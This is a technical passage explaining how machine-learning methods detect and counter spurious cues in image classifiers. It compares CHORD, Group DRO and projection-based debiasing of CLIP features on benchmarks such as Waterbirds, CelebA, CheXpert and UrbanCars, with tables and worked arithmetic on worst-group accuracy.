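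(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1

For the method to detect the cue, the cue has to be about 1.05 times as strong as the right feature when 95% of examples are aligned, and 1.41 times as strong when 75% are. Below these values, the counter-examples stay closer to their own class average, so the method misses the cue.

CHORD tries to detect more cues by measuring d in the features of several pretrained networks as well as those of the model it is correcting. Each network's features give a separate split of every class. CHORD then tests each split in the original model by shrinking the features that differ most between its two parts, and keeps an outlier only if the shrinking brings it back to its own class average. It retrains the last layer with half of every batch drawn from the kept outliers, so it too upweights presumed counter-examples.

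| Dataset | Standard training | One set of features | CHORD | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 84.3% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| CheXpert | 31.2% | 70.2% | 71.4% | 74.5% |

These are worst-group accuracies, and only Group DRO used group labels in training. On the CheXpert X-rays, CHORD more than doubled the worst group's accuracy, but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.6%. The additional networks contributed only about one point on CheXpert.

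Li and colleagues don't report how many of the selected examples are real counter-examples, so the only evidence that the search succeeded is accuracy, which is indirect. On CelebA, adding one completely random split to the original model's own split raised worst-group accuracy by about one point, so a small gain doesn't show that a split corresponds to a cue. However, replacing all six pretrained networks' splits with random ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.1% to 75.3%, so the networks' splits do matter.

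The search and the retraining also use the validation images, which in Waterbirds are balanced by background. With only images like those in the training set, CHORD would have far fewer counter-examples.

### Two planted cues in UrbanCars

All these searches can return several candidates, and a dataset can contain several cues. In UrbanCars, a benchmark made for this situation, the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture also has a city or country background and an added object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and both usually match the type of car.

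The figures Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues give in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* imply about 8,000 training images, with each of the two cues matching the car in 95% of them. If the cues are independent, both point to the wrong answer in 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.25% of the images, or about 20. The paper reports accuracy on test images where both cues are wrong, using the lower of the accuracies for the two types of car.

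Mertia and colleagues used fixed features from the image-and-text model CLIP. Three of the debiasing methods they tested use a language model to guess the spurious attributes from the class names, then try to remove those attributes from the features. They trained the same type of linear classifier on each set of features. For two methods, they also replaced the guesses with descriptions of the true cues.

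| Method | Language model's guesses | True cues named |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3.23% | 17.74% |
| RoboShot | 8.06% | not tested |
| PRISM-mini | 11.29% | 20.97% |
| No debiasing | 38.71% | 38.71% |

The language model's guesses were part of the problem. It can guess that country cars often appear against country backgrounds, because text contains that association. General knowledge offers little help in guessing the added object, which is an artefact of how the researchers composed the pictures. The markers and image corners in the COVID-19 X-rays might be equally hard to guess from the words "COVID-19" and "healthy".

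Using the correct names raised both scores, but both remained below the score for the untreated features. All the percentages are multiples of 1/62, so the hardest group probably contains 62 images. The gap between 20.97% and 38.71% is then 11 images, which is large enough to take seriously, but the two debiasing methods differ by only two images.

### Why naming a cue does not remove it

These methods don't upweight counter-examples. They project the features, which means removing the part that lies along a direction associated with the cue. If u is a direction of length 1 and x is an image's list of features, the simplest projection is

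new x = x − (x · u) · u

The direction usually comes from text. For the background, it might be the difference between CLIP's features for "a city street" and "a country road". Naming the bias correctly therefore helps only if the text direction matches how the cue appears in image features.

Removing one cue can also leave much of another. Mertia and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the text directions for the background and the object. Removing the background direction would leave 1 − 0.58², or about 66%, of the squared length of the object direction. A classifier trained on the new features can rely on what remains of that direction. The researchers consider this a likely reason for the failure. But it can't be the whole explanation, because projecting out both directions at once would remove them completely, however much they overlap.

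A projection can also remove information the classifier needs. Pairs of pictures with the same type of car and the same background had an average similarity of 0.630 in CLIP's features. Changing only the background lowered this to 0.589, about as much as changing only the type of car, which lowered it to 0.584. The two changes may well share directions. The descriptions use "urban" and "country" for both the cars and their surroundings, so a text direction for the background could easily contain part of the direction for the car.

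Correct names sometimes help. Mertia and colleagues also classified images without training a classifier, by comparing each image's features with CLIP's features for a description of each class. With this approach, accuracy on the hardest group was 0% for CLIP alone, 30.65% for PRISM with the true cues, and 58.06% for FairerCLIP, a method that requires a person to name the attribute. FairerCLIP's accuracy was only 8.06% when they trained a linear classifier on its features. The outcome depends on how a method removes the cue and how the features are used afterwards.

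Mertia and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require naming the cues. It looks for pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have very similar features. Of the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% share at least one cue, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method learns a linear transformation that pushes these similar pairs apart and pulls dissimilar images of the same class together. Accuracy on the hardest group rose to 81.18%.

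This method still depends on counter-examples. If a city car and a country car share a background, the background must be misleading for one of them, which makes that car a counter-example. A dataset with no counter-examples would have no such pairs. On the BFFHQ face photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.0% with 0.5% counter-examples to 95.9% with 5%.

DINOv3, a pretrained network that learns from images alone, helped almost as much. A plain linear classifier using its features correctly classified 80.65% of the hardest group without any debiasing. The new method raised this to 83.87%, a difference of about two images.

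The projection methods failed, but that doesn't show how well upweighting would work with the same names. A developer who knew both cues could label them on every training image and give the eight groups equal total weight. Since naming the cues adds no new counter-examples, the roughly 20 images that contradict both cues would then carry a quarter of the weight, and the effective sample size would fall from 8,000 to about 290.
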